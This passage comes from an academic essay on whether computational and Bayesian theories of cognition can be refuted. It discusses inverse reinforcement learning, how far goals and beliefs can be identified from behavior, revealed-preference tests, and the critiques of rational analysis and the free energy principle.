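Another method is to require the same prior to explain several tasks. *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* reports an experiment in which people made choices in one task involving gains and another involving losses. A model with one prior for both tasks fitted their choices better than a model with a separate prior for each. The single-prior model best described an estimated 58 percent of participants in one block of trials and 69 percent in the other. This supports a shared prior, but the more flexible model seems to describe a substantial minority better, and the comparison can't rule out explanations that neither model includes.

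Adjustable numbers also protect a model less than one might expect if its structure stays fixed. Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, describe a task in which people saw between 2 and 16 tilted patterns and judged which of two categories the sequence came from. In one model, people combined the evidence perfectly but sometimes made errors in choosing their answer. In the other, they made errors while combining the evidence. Each model had a single adjustable noise level. In simulations, the second model's variability grew steadily with sequence length, as it did in the human data. The first model's variability was the same at every length, and adjusting the noise could raise or lower it but not make it grow with length.

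Palminteri and colleagues recommend simulating every candidate model in this way, because a model can rank first in a statistical comparison and still fail to produce the effect it is supposed to explain. In their survey of studies in leading journals, up to 82 percent omitted such simulations.

### Inferring rewards from behavior

The deer makes one decision at a time, but most goals involve a series of decisions. Economists and computer scientists have both tried to infer the goals behind such series. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a record of past behavior is often not enough to predict what people will do under new conditions. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the taxes have varied too little to show how people would respond to lower ones. Economists therefore estimated what Danish car owners want and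 used those estimates to predict their behavior under taxes that Denmark had never tried.

In computer science this is called inverse reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. A policy is a rule for acting in each state. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They started with an optimal policy and asked which reward functions could make that policy optimal.

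Their answer is a set of inequalities. Let R be the list of rewards, P_π the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the observed policy, and P_a the same table for an alternative action a. Let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R adds up the discounted rewards the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. The inequality therefore requires the policy's next state to be worth at least as much, on average, as the next state after any other action. Setting every reward to zero always satisfies it, because any behavior is then optimal.

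Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate ambiguities about an agent's rewards that don't matter from ones that more experiments can remove. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, never changes what an agent should do. Other ambiguities come from the environment. If a mouse in a maze always goes to the arm with cheese, rather than the arm with water or the empty one, we learn that it likes cheese best, but not whether it prefers water to nothing.

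Blocking the cheese arm answers that question, and gambles can measure the strength of the preference. Call the value of cheese 1 and the value of the empty arm 0. If the mouse prefers water to an even chance of cheese, water is worth at least ½, and the experimenter can try a 75 percent chance next. Each test halves the range, so ten tests narrow the value to within about a thousandth. Amin and Singh proved more generally that a learner who can set any rules of movement between a fixed set of states can recover an optimal agent's rewards, apart from scale and an added constant. The number of experiments required grows only logarithmically.

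When an agent plans for the long term, observing it in a single environment leaves more than the strength of its preferences unknown. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that expert behavior alone determines rewards only up to a "potential". The potential assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s, and γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is added to the agent's reward whenever it moves from s to s′. Over a whole journey, the agent loses at each step the number it gained at the previous one, so only the starting state's number remains. The extra rewards therefore favor no route over another, though they can make some individual steps look very attractive.

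These extra rewards cancel for only one value of γ. This helps explain why observing behavior under the same rewards but two different discount factors can identify those rewards up to a constant, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Observing behavior in sufficiently different environments can do the same. Cao and colleagues assumed a particular kind of randomness in the agent's choices. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds a condition for checking whether a given set of experts and environments is enough.

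#### When the goal is known and the beliefs are not

Beliefs can remain uncertain even if an observer knows the rewards. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine an AI system that chooses between two treatments and knows how well each works in ordinary patients. The first succeeds in 40 percent and the second in 60 percent. The system then meets patients whose blood pressure another drug has changed. Two models of the disease fit all the earlier results equally well. In one, the first treatment now works in 20 percent of patients and the second in 80 percent. In the other, the first works in 80 percent and the second in 40 percent. An observer who has seen only ordinary patients can't tell which model the system relies on, and so can't predict its choice.

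Bellot and colleagues also proved when an observer can rule out some of the system's choices in a new environment. Roughly, this is easier if the new condition was already common among the earlier cases. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a more extreme result for agents whose goals concern only the next step. Even the complete policy of an optimal agent of this kind puts no useful limits on the probabilities of its actions' outcomes. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, and the answer is the same whether the chances are 90 and 80 percent or 9 and 8 percent.

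### Goals and planning methods

All these methods of recovering goals assume that the agent chooses optimally or makes mistakes of a known kind. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped this assumption because people often make systematic mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and confusion. A pair (p, R) is an acceptable explanation of the person's actual policy π if p(R) = π.

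Every reward function then has a planner that fits, because one can choose a planner that ignores the rewards and always produces π. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

The obvious reply is that such explanations are contrived and that we should prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and they show that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

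- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
- The person has the negative of those rewards and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

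The argument is that no acceptable explanation can be much simpler than π, because a computer needs only a short extra instruction to produce π by applying the planner to the rewards. A short program can also build each of the three absurd explanations from π, so none of them is much more complex than π.

A sensible explanation, in which a planner p pursues a reward function R, also has an opposite that fits the same behavior. The planner −p treats any reward function as its negative, so −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. For example, someone who plays chess fairly well can be described as wanting to win and being fairly good at it, or as wanting to lose and being terrible at it. The two explanations differ by only two minus signs, so we can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one.

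These results depend on a programming language in which the basic steps are short. One could invent a language that describes the sensible explanation with a single symbol, but choosing it for that reason would assume the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because a good account of human irrationality would have to include many details. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

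The problem is serious for someone building a machine to serve human goals. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, its mistake is at least half as bad as the worst possible one under some reward function that fits the person's behavior. The problem is less serious for a scientist who only wants to predict the person, because all the competing explanations predict the same policy. That policy is a mapping from situations to actions, and a single contrary action would refute a claim about what the mapping is. This is a difficulty for the argument that a computational theory needs a functional account to be tested, because here the claim about the mapping is easy to test and the claim about the goal is not.

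### Assumptions that narrow down the goal

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. They think people must already share many of them, because we often agree about what other people want and when they are being foolish.

Researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, so that better actions are exponentially more likely. This rules out the explanation that a chess player who wins is trying to lose but is terrible at it. But the assumption handles systematic mistakes badly. If someone regularly eats more chocolate than they think they should, researchers who rely on it will conclude that the person wants to eat that much. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how much ambiguity remains under each of the standard assumptions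 about behavior, and how far a person's behavior can depart from an assumption before researchers using it draw false conclusions about the person's goals. These results don't establish which assumption is true.

In *Computational Rationality*, Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) suggest specifying the planner in advance. They observe that cognitive scientists usually explain a gap between ideal and actual behavior by citing the mind's limitations or by proposing a different goal or environment. If a chess player misses the best move in an endgame, one can blame a limited search through the possibilities. Lewis and colleagues ask theorists to specify the machine and its limits, the environment it has adapted to, and the measure of success. The theory then predicts the behavior of the best program the machine can run. A theorist could still revise any of these after a failed prediction, but the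 change would be visible, and other experiments could test it.

Looking inside the agent may also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, Bob bets confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that his hand is even better. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it calls when its estimated chance of winning is high or low, and whether it bases that estimate on the cards or on Bob's behavior. We would still have to establish what the program's variables stand for.

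We could more easily tell the two explanations apart by watching Alice play a hand in which she can see Bob's cards. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, this works only because we assume that her planning method doesn't change conveniently from one hand to the next. That seems very reasonable, though her behavior alone can't prove it.

### A buyer who cannot be maximizing anything

Most of the examples so far show how hard it is to refute a theory with an adjustable goal, but economics has a theory that is easy to refute even though its goal is almost completely free.

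A buyer has four dollars a day to spend on apples and pears. On the first day, apples cost one dollar and pears cost two, and the buyer buys two pears. On the second day, apples cost two dollars and pears cost one, and the buyer buys two apples. With apples listed first, the prices are (1, 2) and then (2, 1), and the purchases are (0, 2) and then (2, 0).

Suppose that the buyer is maximizing some utility function u, that it stays the same on both days, and that more fruit is always better. On the first day, two apples and one pear would also have cost four dollars, so the buyer must like two pears at least as much as that. But two apples and one pear are better than two apples alone. Therefore

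u(0, 2) ≥ u(2, 1) > u(2, 0).

On the second day, the buyer could have had one apple and two pears for four dollars, and by the same reasoning

u(2, 0) ≥ u(1, 2) > u(0, 2).

These can't both be true, so no such utility function fits. This refutes the theory that the buyer is maximizing utility, even though we never proposed what the buyer wants.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved a theorem that covers any finite number of purchases. If the buyer chooses bundle xᵢ at prices pᵢ, a stable, increasing utility function fits the purchases exactly when there are numbers Uᵢ and positive numbers λᵢ such that, for every pair of purchases i and j,

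Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ).

Here Uᵢ is the utility of a bundle, λᵢ is roughly the value of an extra dollar at the time of purchase, and pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ) is how much more the other bundle would have cost. Each bundle our buyer rejected was two dollars cheaper than the one chosen, so the theorem requires U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

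Even if a buyer's purchases pass the test, they don't determine the buyer's goal. Suppose the buyer had taken four apples on the first day and four pears on the second. These purchases fit a goal of getting as many pieces of fruit as possible, or u = x + y. They also fit a preference for large amounts of one kind, such as u = x² + y², under which each extra apple is worth more than the last. Afriat's theorem implies that such data can never establish this second sort of preference, because whenever any increasing utility function fits the purchases, so does a concave one, under which extra fruit never becomes more valuable as the amount grows.

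Prices affect how severe the test is. If prices stay the same and the buyer has more money on the second day, any two purchases that use the whole budget will pass. The test is severe when each day's prices make the other day's purchase affordable, as they did for our buyer.

A defender of the strong version of the objection could reply that "more fruit is better" is already a claim about success. This is true, and the test depends on it, because a buyer who is indifferent to everything can buy anything, just like the agent with zero rewards. But the claim is far less than a full functional account, because it doesn't specify what the fruit is for or how the buyer compares apples with pears. The theory is testable because the economist has settled the domain in advance, by deciding what counts as the same good and assuming that the same tastes apply on both days.

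An economist can keep the theory by giving up these assumptions. The buyer's tastes may have changed overnight, or the buyer may enjoy owning whatever is expensive. In the second case, a two-dollar pear is a different good from a one-dollar pear, so the two purchases no longer conflict. If the economist lets every change in price create a new good, the theory can explain any purchases. But if the economist does so only for this buyer, that is a new prediction, which a shopkeeper could test by hiding the price tags until the buyer has chosen.

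## The dispute over Bayesian models of the mind

Bayesian models treat perception and reasoning as the best way to combine prior beliefs with new evidence. Critics think that such models can explain any behavior, because when people don't behave as predicted, the modeler simply changes the model's assumptions about prior beliefs or the penalties for error. Each model states a problem that the mind is solving, so the dispute is about whether a computational theory can avoid refutation even when it includes an account of function.

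### Anderson's six steps

Many of the models descend from rational analysis, which the psychologist John Anderson introduced in 1990. Anderson complained that his colleagues were pulling hidden mental mechanisms out of "an infinite grab bag" because they happened to fit certain experiments. He proposed to begin with the problem instead:

1. State the goals of the cognitive system precisely.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which the system is adapted.
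3. Make as few assumptions as possible about the limits on its computing power.
4. Work out the optimal behavior, given the goals, the environment and the limits.
5. Compare this behavior with the results of experiments.
6. If they don't match, revise the earlier steps and try again.

Steps 1 and 2 are a functional account. They describe the system's task and environment, and the goals also determine what counts as success. The mapping appears only in step 4, as the solution to a problem the theorist has already described.

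Anderson and Lael Schooler applied the method to forgetting in 1991. They assumed that the goal of memory is to keep the items a person is most likely to need, since nobody can search through everything. To model the environment, they counted how often words recurred in the front-page headlines of the *New York Times*. The longer a word had been absent, the less likely it was to return, and each doubling of the delay cut the chance by roughly the same proportion. Human recall declines in much the same way. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis (2012) relay the objection that people write the headlines, so the newspaper may be a product of human memory and not an independent measure of the demands on it.

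Step 6 causes most of the problems. A researcher who returns to step 2 after a failed prediction may be correcting a mistake about the environment or inventing an environment to fit the data. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) also points out in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* that the method does not specify what to do if no revision makes the predictions match the data.

### The critics' case

Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, objected that much of this research tries to explain behavior from rational principles alone and leaves out the psychological and neural processes that produce it. They compared it to behaviorism, the school of psychology that studied only stimuli and responses. They also thought it neglected the environment, even though rational analysis starts there, because modelers usually assumed what the world was like and seldom measured it.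 The second complaint is more damaging to a functional account, because a guess about the environment is no more secure than a guess about a mechanism.

In *The imaginary fundamentalists* (2011), Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied that nobody holds the view that Jones and Love attack. They wrote that Bayesian researchers care a great deal about algorithms, neural circuits and the structure of the environment. *Enlightenment grows from fundamentals* (2011) agrees that models should include the mind's processes but rejects the division into two camps, because the detailed work depends on the abstract work. However, Bowers and Davis quote two researchers who expressed something like the view Jones and Love attack. In 2001, the two proposed to put aside "endless debates" about the mind's structure and study only the problems that organisms solve. Bowers and Davis add that such extreme views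 are rare.

Bowers and Davis concentrate on what modelers do after a failed prediction. One of their examples is an illusion in which moving objects look slower when contrast is low, which may be why drivers speed up in fog. In 2002 Yair Weiss and colleagues explained the illusion by assuming that people expect most things to move slowly. In a simple version of their model, the prior is again a bell curve around zero with variance K. If the eye's errors have variance σ², the best estimate of the speed is K/(K + σ²) times the measurement. When K is four times σ², a car measured at 50 kilometers an hour seems to be going 40. Fog increases the errors, and when σ² equals K, a car with the same measured speed seems to be going 25.

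Weiss and colleagues said they had no direct evidence for this prior. In 2006 Peter Thompson and colleagues reported that low contrast often makes fast movement look faster. The formula cannot produce this effect, because K/(K + σ²) is always less than 1. In the same year Alan Stocker and Eero Simoncelli wrote that a Bayesian model could fit such results if the prior rose again at high speeds. Bowers and Davis object that this new prior was introduced only to fit the data. But the episode also shows that the original model, with its simple bell curve, was refutable, though the general idea that motion perception is optimal inference survived.

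Researchers can adjust the goals they attribute to people as easily as they can adjust priors. Goalkeepers stop the most penalty kicks when they wait to see where the ball is going, but elite goalkeepers nearly always jump early. In 2009 Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues suggested that jumping early is optimal because goalkeepers also want to avoid the feeling of having let in a goal without trying. Bowers and Davis find this reasonable, but they object that if goalkeepers had waited, researchers could have called that optimal too. The explanation would be much stronger if someone first measured how bad different goalkeepers feel when they let in a goal after jumping and after waiting, then used the results to predict which of them jump early.

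A third example, from research on reasoning, is Peter Wason's card task. People see cards marked A, K, 2 and 7 and choose which to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 2 on the other". Only the A and the 7 could break the rule, but people often choose the A and the 2. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that this choice is sensible if people assume that the things a rule mentions are rare. For example, someone who suspects that a rare berry causes a rare rash can expect to learn more by asking people with the rash what they have eaten than by asking people without it.

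The cards marked A and 2 aren't rare among the four on the table, though. Walter Schroyens and Walter Schaeken also looked at 65 experiments in which people judged whether conclusions followed from such rules, and found that the same theory fitted the results only if A and 2 were assumed to be fairly common. Oaksford and Chater answered that people treat the rule as a conjecture in the card task and as an assertion in the other experiments. This may be true, and an experimenter could check it by presenting the rule as a conjecture in both kinds of experiment. Without that check, this explanation is an auxiliary assumption that protects the theory from the one result the assumption was introduced to explain.

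Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis made a related criticism in *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* (2013). They argued that researchers choose which tasks to study as well as which models to fit to each task. A long list of successes is less impressive if researchers chose the tasks and models partly because the models fit.

### Frameworks and models

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that the critics were trying to refute a framework, which is a general set of tools for building models. An experiment can refute a model, because a model makes specific assumptions about one phenomenon, but it cannot directly refute the framework. For example, finding that a particular microbe does not cause a disease does not refute the germ theory of disease. Griffiths and colleagues, citing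 the philosopher Imre Lakatos, think that frameworks survive by being productive. A good framework keeps generating new predictions that experiments confirm, while a bad one needs constant patching.

They also deny that most Bayesian modelers set out to show that people are optimal. Humans have about 1,000 types of smell receptor and can recognize thousands of odors, and nobody could do exact Bayesian inference over all of those in a reasonable time. Modelers use the optimal solution to work out which problem people are solving. Once a modeler has specified the problem, the assumption of optimality fixes the solution. On this view, experiments on a Bayesian model can therefore test only its description of the problem, which is an account of function.

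Griffiths and colleagues respond to the charge that Bayesian models are too flexible by arguing that rival models are just as flexible, but less explicitly so. People recognize common words faster than rare ones, and the advantage grows with the logarithm of a word's frequency. Designers of neural network models of reading had built in a logarithm because it fitted the data, whereas Dennis Norris's "Bayesian reader" explains the effect by using a word's frequency as its prior probability. This is an advantage as long as the prior comes from counting words. But Bowers and Davis point out that people also recognize words faster if they learned them early in life, and that Norris was willing to include this in the prior too. If the prior can include anything that speeds up reading, it no longer explains why those things speed it up.

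In *Is That What Bayesians Believe?* (2012), Bowers and Davis agreed that a framework should be judged by its productivity but denied that the Bayesian framework had passed that test, because its supporters rarely compared their models with serious alternatives. They were also surprised by the claim that optimality was not the point of Bayesian models, since Weiss and colleagues had titled their article on the speed illusion *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*.

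The distinction between frameworks and models is sound, but it protects only the language of priors, likelihoods and costs. The statement that human motion perception is nearly optimal is a claim about the world, so the distinction doesn't protect it. Griffiths and colleagues concede that anyone who makes such a claim needs strong constraints on the assumptions. The constraints are necessary because priors and costs can trade off against each other.

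Griffiths and colleagues also compare studying the mind without considering its function to studying a pocket calculator without any idea that it does arithmetic. But arithmetic is the calculator's mapping from inputs to outputs, so a computational theory with no account of function would supply everything the example requires.

### Combining sight and touch

The best reply to the critics is an experiment reported in 2002 by Marc Ernst and Martin Banks, who had almost nothing to adjust in their model. People judged the height of a raised ridge by sight, by touch, or by both at once. Ernst and Banks first measured how reliably people could tell which of two ridges was taller with each sense alone, then used these measurements to predict people's judgments when they used both.

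Suppose that sight gives an estimate x with variance 1 and touch gives an estimate y with variance 4. If each is right on average and their errors are independent, a person who gives sight the weight w and touch the weight 1 − w has a combined variance of

w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 4.

The combined variance is smallest when w is 0.8. In general, each sense should get a weight proportional to one divided by its variance, so here the weights are in the ratio 1 to ¼, which gives 0.8 and 0.2. The combined variance is then 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, which is lower than the variance of either sense alone.

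To find out which weights people use, an experimenter can make the two senses disagree. If the ridge looks 50 millimeters high but feels 55 millimeters high, the best estimate is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 55, or 51. Other strategies give different results:

| Strategy | Average judgment when the senses disagree (mm) | Variance when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Use sight only | 50 | 1 |
| Average the two equally | 52.5 | 1.25 |
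| Use sight on 80 percent of trials and touch on the rest | 51 | 1.6 |
| Weight by reliability | 51 | 0.8 |

Someone who blends the senses and someone who switches between them can give the same average judgment, so the test must also measure the variance. In this example, the predicted variance of 0.8 makes the typical error only about 11 percent smaller than with sight alone. When the senses are equally reliable, the typical error should shrink by 29 percent, which is easier to detect.

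Ernst and Banks varied the reliability of sight by adding visual noise at four levels. If the noise raises the variance of sight from 1 to 16, the weights should reverse to 0.2 for sight and 0.8 for touch, and the combined variance should be 3.2. They called the results "remarkably similar" to the optimal predictions. A failure would have been hard to explain away, because the variances came from separate trials and the formula has no other adjustable numbers. Defenders of the theory could still have blamed the assumption of independent errors, but that assumption is specific enough to test.

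A functional account was useful here because the single goal of minimizing error yields a different pair of weights for each level of noise. But the same experiment could have tested the weights 0.8 and 0.2 even if someone had proposed them for no reason. Together, these points support the weak version of the objection about testing, but not the strong one.

The experiment supports Bayesian models less than many people think. In *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, Zednik and Jäkel note that Ernst and Banks used neither priors nor costs, although their rule can be derived from Bayesian assumptions. Priors and costs are the two most adjustable parts of the theory, and it is probably no accident that its clearest success did without them. The result also provides little evidence about the brain's procedure. In *How does Bayesian reverse-engineering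 work?* (2014), Zednik and Jäkel cite an argument by Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian that any system that adds the two estimates with the right weights will perform just as well, even if it looks up the weights in a table.

Measuring the prior in advance is harder, but Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum did so in 2006. They asked students questions such as how long a man who is now 39 will live. The students' answers often matched those of a model whose prior came from real life spans. Michael Mozer and colleagues then showed that a much simpler procedure, in which each person recalls only two cases, accounted for the answers equally well. In later experiments by Stephan Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Michael Kalish, the Bayesian model did better than the two-case procedure. Together, these studies give decent support to the claim that people's predictions reflect real life spans, but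 much less to the claim that people have detailed knowledge of how those life spans are distributed.

### Evidence of suboptimal perception

Optimality claims with fixed assumptions can also fail. In 2003 Julia Trommershäuser, Maloney and Michael Landy asked people to earn points by touching a green area on a screen while avoiding overlapping red areas, which lost them points. People aimed very close to the best place, given how much their movements varied. But the best place always lay on an obvious line of symmetry. When the same researchers and Shih-Wei Wu used layouts where it lay well away from such a line, performance fell sharply. People had apparently been relying on symmetry, a shortcut that happened to give the optimal answer in the first experiment.

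In *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making* (2018), Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison collected many more failures and sorted them into eight classes. For example, people set the boundary between two answers in the wrong place and let it drift. They trade speed against accuracy badly, report too much or too little confidence, and sometimes weight different sources of evidence wrongly, unlike the people who judged the ridges. Rahnev and Denison concluded that researchers should stop asking whether perception is optimal and build detailed models of what observers actually do.

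Some researchers replied by defending optimal models as a standard that shows people's limitations. Others suggested that behavior that looks poor in a laboratory may be optimal in the natural environment, or when the time and effort of thinking are taken into account. Rahnev and Denison answered that much of the disagreement came from different uses of the word "optimal", and that most people on both sides accept that behavior is sensible but can't be predicted from optimality alone. They seem to be right. Researchers can legitimately appeal to natural environments and the effort of thinking, but the critics' original worry returns unless someone measures them.

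### Putting mismatches to work

Zednik and Jäkel use a simple task to show that an optimal model can be repaired in many ways. An experimenter shows people bars from two equally common categories. Bars in category A average 10 centimeters and bars in category B average 12, both with a standard deviation of 1. To make as few mistakes as possible, a person should answer A for any bar shorter than 11 centimeters and B for any longer one.

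Suppose somebody instead switches from answering A to answering B at 11.5 centimeters, a length that B bars are about 2.7 times as likely as A bars to have. As with the two deer, this behavior could be optimal for either of two reasons. The person might believe that A bars are 2.7 times as common as B bars, or wrongly answering B might be 2.7 times as bad as wrongly answering A.

Zednik and Jäkel describe four kinds of "tweak" for dealing with mismatches between a model and people's behavior. A modeler can add a limitation, such as an inability to tell 11 centimeters from 11.1, which would explain why people switch gradually but not why they switch late. The modeler can also suppose that short bars are more common outside the laboratory, or that the person wrongly believes they are more common inside it. A third option is to suppose that the person finds the button for A easier to press,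 perhaps because they are left-handed. Finally, the modeler can give up on optimality and build the error into the model. Researchers have no agreed rules for choosing among these tweaks.

Behavior alone can sometimes show why a person favors A. Swapping the buttons should reverse the bias if it comes from A being on the left-hand button, but should make no difference if the person expects more A bars.

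Zednik and Jäkel suggest another way to choose, which they call Bayesian reverse-engineering. Researchers use each version of the optimal model to propose algorithms, then use the algorithms to propose neural mechanisms, and experiments can test both. A model at the computational level may then "inherit" its falsifiability from the levels below. This helps when a tweak adds a physical limitation, because physiologists can look for noisy cells. It helps less in other cases because Marr's levels are only loosely coupled. In the bar task, for example, people could give the same answers by comparing each bar with a remembered length instead of calculating probabilities with Bayes' rule.

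A more ambitious approach, bounded rational analysis, treats the mind's limits as part of the problem, whereas Anderson had wanted to assume as little as possible about them. It assumes that people make the best use of limited time, memory and energy, and is close to the computational rationality of Lewis, Howes and Singh. Herbert Simon had proposed in the 1950s that human rationality is bounded, but he thought that people reason rationally until their resources run out, and didn't assume that they use those resources in the best way.

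Fleig-Goldstein argues that an optimal model is useful in this approach mainly because it reveals where people depart from it. Many different procedures produce the optimal answer, so a person's characteristic mistakes are better evidence of which procedure they use. Similarly, when two students give the same answer in an exam, a wrong answer is better evidence of copying than a right one.

He compares this with research on gravity after Newton. Newton's law implies exactly how a planet should move if only the known bodies pull on it, so a departure from that orbit points to something astronomers have left out. They traced a long-standing anomaly in the orbits of Jupiter and Saturn to an effect the two planets have on each other. Once they included this effect, they could see a departure in the orbit of Uranus, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Each correction assumed the law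 and all the earlier corrections, so each success was further evidence for them.

Fleig-Goldstein's main psychological example begins with Anderson's theory of how people sort things into categories. An ideal learner sorting a series of insects would consider every way of grouping them and update the probability of each grouping after every new insect. But ten insects can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and twenty in more than 50 trillion. Anderson therefore assumed that people settle on the most probable grouping after each insect and then decide only where the next one fits.

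Adam Sanborn, Griffiths and Daniel Navarro thought this choice arbitrary and compared several ways of approximating the ideal. One was a particle filter, which keeps a small number of groupings, or "particles", and chooses them at random in proportion to their probability. It came close to the ideal with 100 particles, but it matched people best with only one, and it then reproduced two of their mistakes. The first is that people's categories depend on the order in which they see the objects. The second is that if the ideal learner gives one grouping a 90 percent chance of being right and another 10 percent, about nine people in ten choose the first and the rest choose the second, so they are right 82 percent of the time instead of the 90 percent they would achieve by always choosing the first.

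Thomas Icard found in simulations that ten particles do better than one, which left open why people would use only one. He calculated that a second particle would improve performance so little that it would be worth adding only if the resources it used were worth less than 1 or 2 percent of the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong prediction. A single particle chosen at random also did slightly worse than Anderson's rule of always keeping the most probable grouping. Icard suggested that the brain is noisy and that removing the noise would take more resources than the 2 or 3 percent gain would justify.

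The analogy with astronomy is illuminating, but the psychological work is unfinished. Astronomers could check for Neptune with a telescope, whereas Icard inferred the effort each particle requires from the behavior that this effort is supposed to explain. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that the next step is to show that the same estimates of effort improve predictions elsewhere. Research on anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one considers, goes a little further. Falk Lieder and colleagues explained anchoring as a process of adjustment that people cut short to save effort. Their model also reproduces the finding that paying people for accuracy reduces the bias when they come up with the starting number themselves, but not when an experimenter provides it. That finding was more than ten years old, so this was not a risky prediction.

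Astronomy also shows how the strategy can go wrong. After the success with Neptune, astronomers explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit by positing a hidden planet, Vulcan. They never found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the anomaly with a new theory of gravity. Astronomers could recognize the failure because they could use Newton's law to calculate how massive Vulcan had to be and roughly where to look. If nobody can measure a cognitive cost separately, no similar search could show that it doesn't exist.

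### The level at which cognition is Bayesian

Some of the confusion arises because the claim that "cognition is Bayesian" can refer to either the problem people solve or the procedure they use. In *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, Xue and Rahnev (2026) propose testing the procedure separately. Their explicit-Bayes hypothesis is that the mind's algorithms apply Bayes' rule. The hypothesis can hold even if the prior is wrong or the person misjudges the rewards, as long as the algorithm combines a prior with a likelihood as the rule prescribes.

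Suppose people see a brief flash and decide whether it belongs to category A or B. An explicit-Bayes model computes the probability of each category, while a rival model just checks whether the internal signal exceeds a threshold. The two may give the same answers in a simple experiment, in which case the results favor neither. To separate them, Xue and Rahnev suggest a task in which people judge the tilt of striped patches, with four priors, four sets of rewards and four levels of contrast. A model would then have to fit all 64 combinations.

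Confidence reports are a good way to test Bayesian models, because a person who reports being 80 percent sure is reporting the quantity that Bayes' rule computes. In several studies, including some from Rahnev's laboratory, models in which confidence depends on the strength of the evidence did better than models that apply Bayes' rule. Xue and Rahnev call these findings preliminary. The result of any such comparison also depends on which models the researchers include, since someone might later find a better Bayesian model.

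Xue and Rahnev acknowledge that even repeated failures wouldn't refute Bayesian models at the computational level. Some simple rules of thumb, such as using only the most informative clue, never apply Bayes' rule, but one can describe them as Bayesian inference with extreme priors. The new hypothesis is valuable because moving to the algorithmic level makes it clear and refutable. Anyone who says only that people solve problems in a Bayesian way must therefore still fix the priors and costs by some other means.

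### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has taken the flexibility of Bayesian models about as far as it can go. According to his free energy principle, living things act and perceive in ways that keep a quantity called free energy low. If o is what an animal senses, s stands for the possible causes and q for the animal's current beliefs about them, free energy is

F = −ln p(o) + D[q(s), p(s|o)].

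The term −ln p(o) is surprise, which is large when the animal senses something it considered improbable. D measures how far the animal's beliefs are from those Bayes' rule would give, and is zero when the two sets of beliefs are the same.

Suppose the deer thinks a wolf and the wind are equally probable, then hears a loud rustle. As before, the chance of a loud sound is 90 percent for a wolf and 40 percent for the wind, so the rustle had a probability of 0.65 and the surprise is 0.43. Bayes' rule puts the chance of a wolf at 69 percent. If the deer believes this, its free energy is 0.43, the lowest possible. If it is 90 percent sure of a wolf, its free energy is 0.55, and if it is 50 percent sure, 0.51. Changing its beliefs to reduce free energy therefore leads the deer to the Bayesian answer. It can also reduce free energy by acting, since moving somewhere more predictable lowers the surprise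 it can expect.

This leads to a well-known puzzle. An animal that wanted to avoid surprise could sit in a dark, quiet room until it starved. Friston answers that animals don't expect to be in dark rooms. If an animal gives darkness a probability of 1 percent, being in the dark has a surprise of 4.6, and the animal should leave. But if another animal stays, one can say that it gives darkness a probability of 99 percent, which makes the surprise only 0.01. The principle is compatible with both animals because it doesn't specify what either of them expects. It can also accommodate goals, because prior beliefs can replace an agent's rewards.

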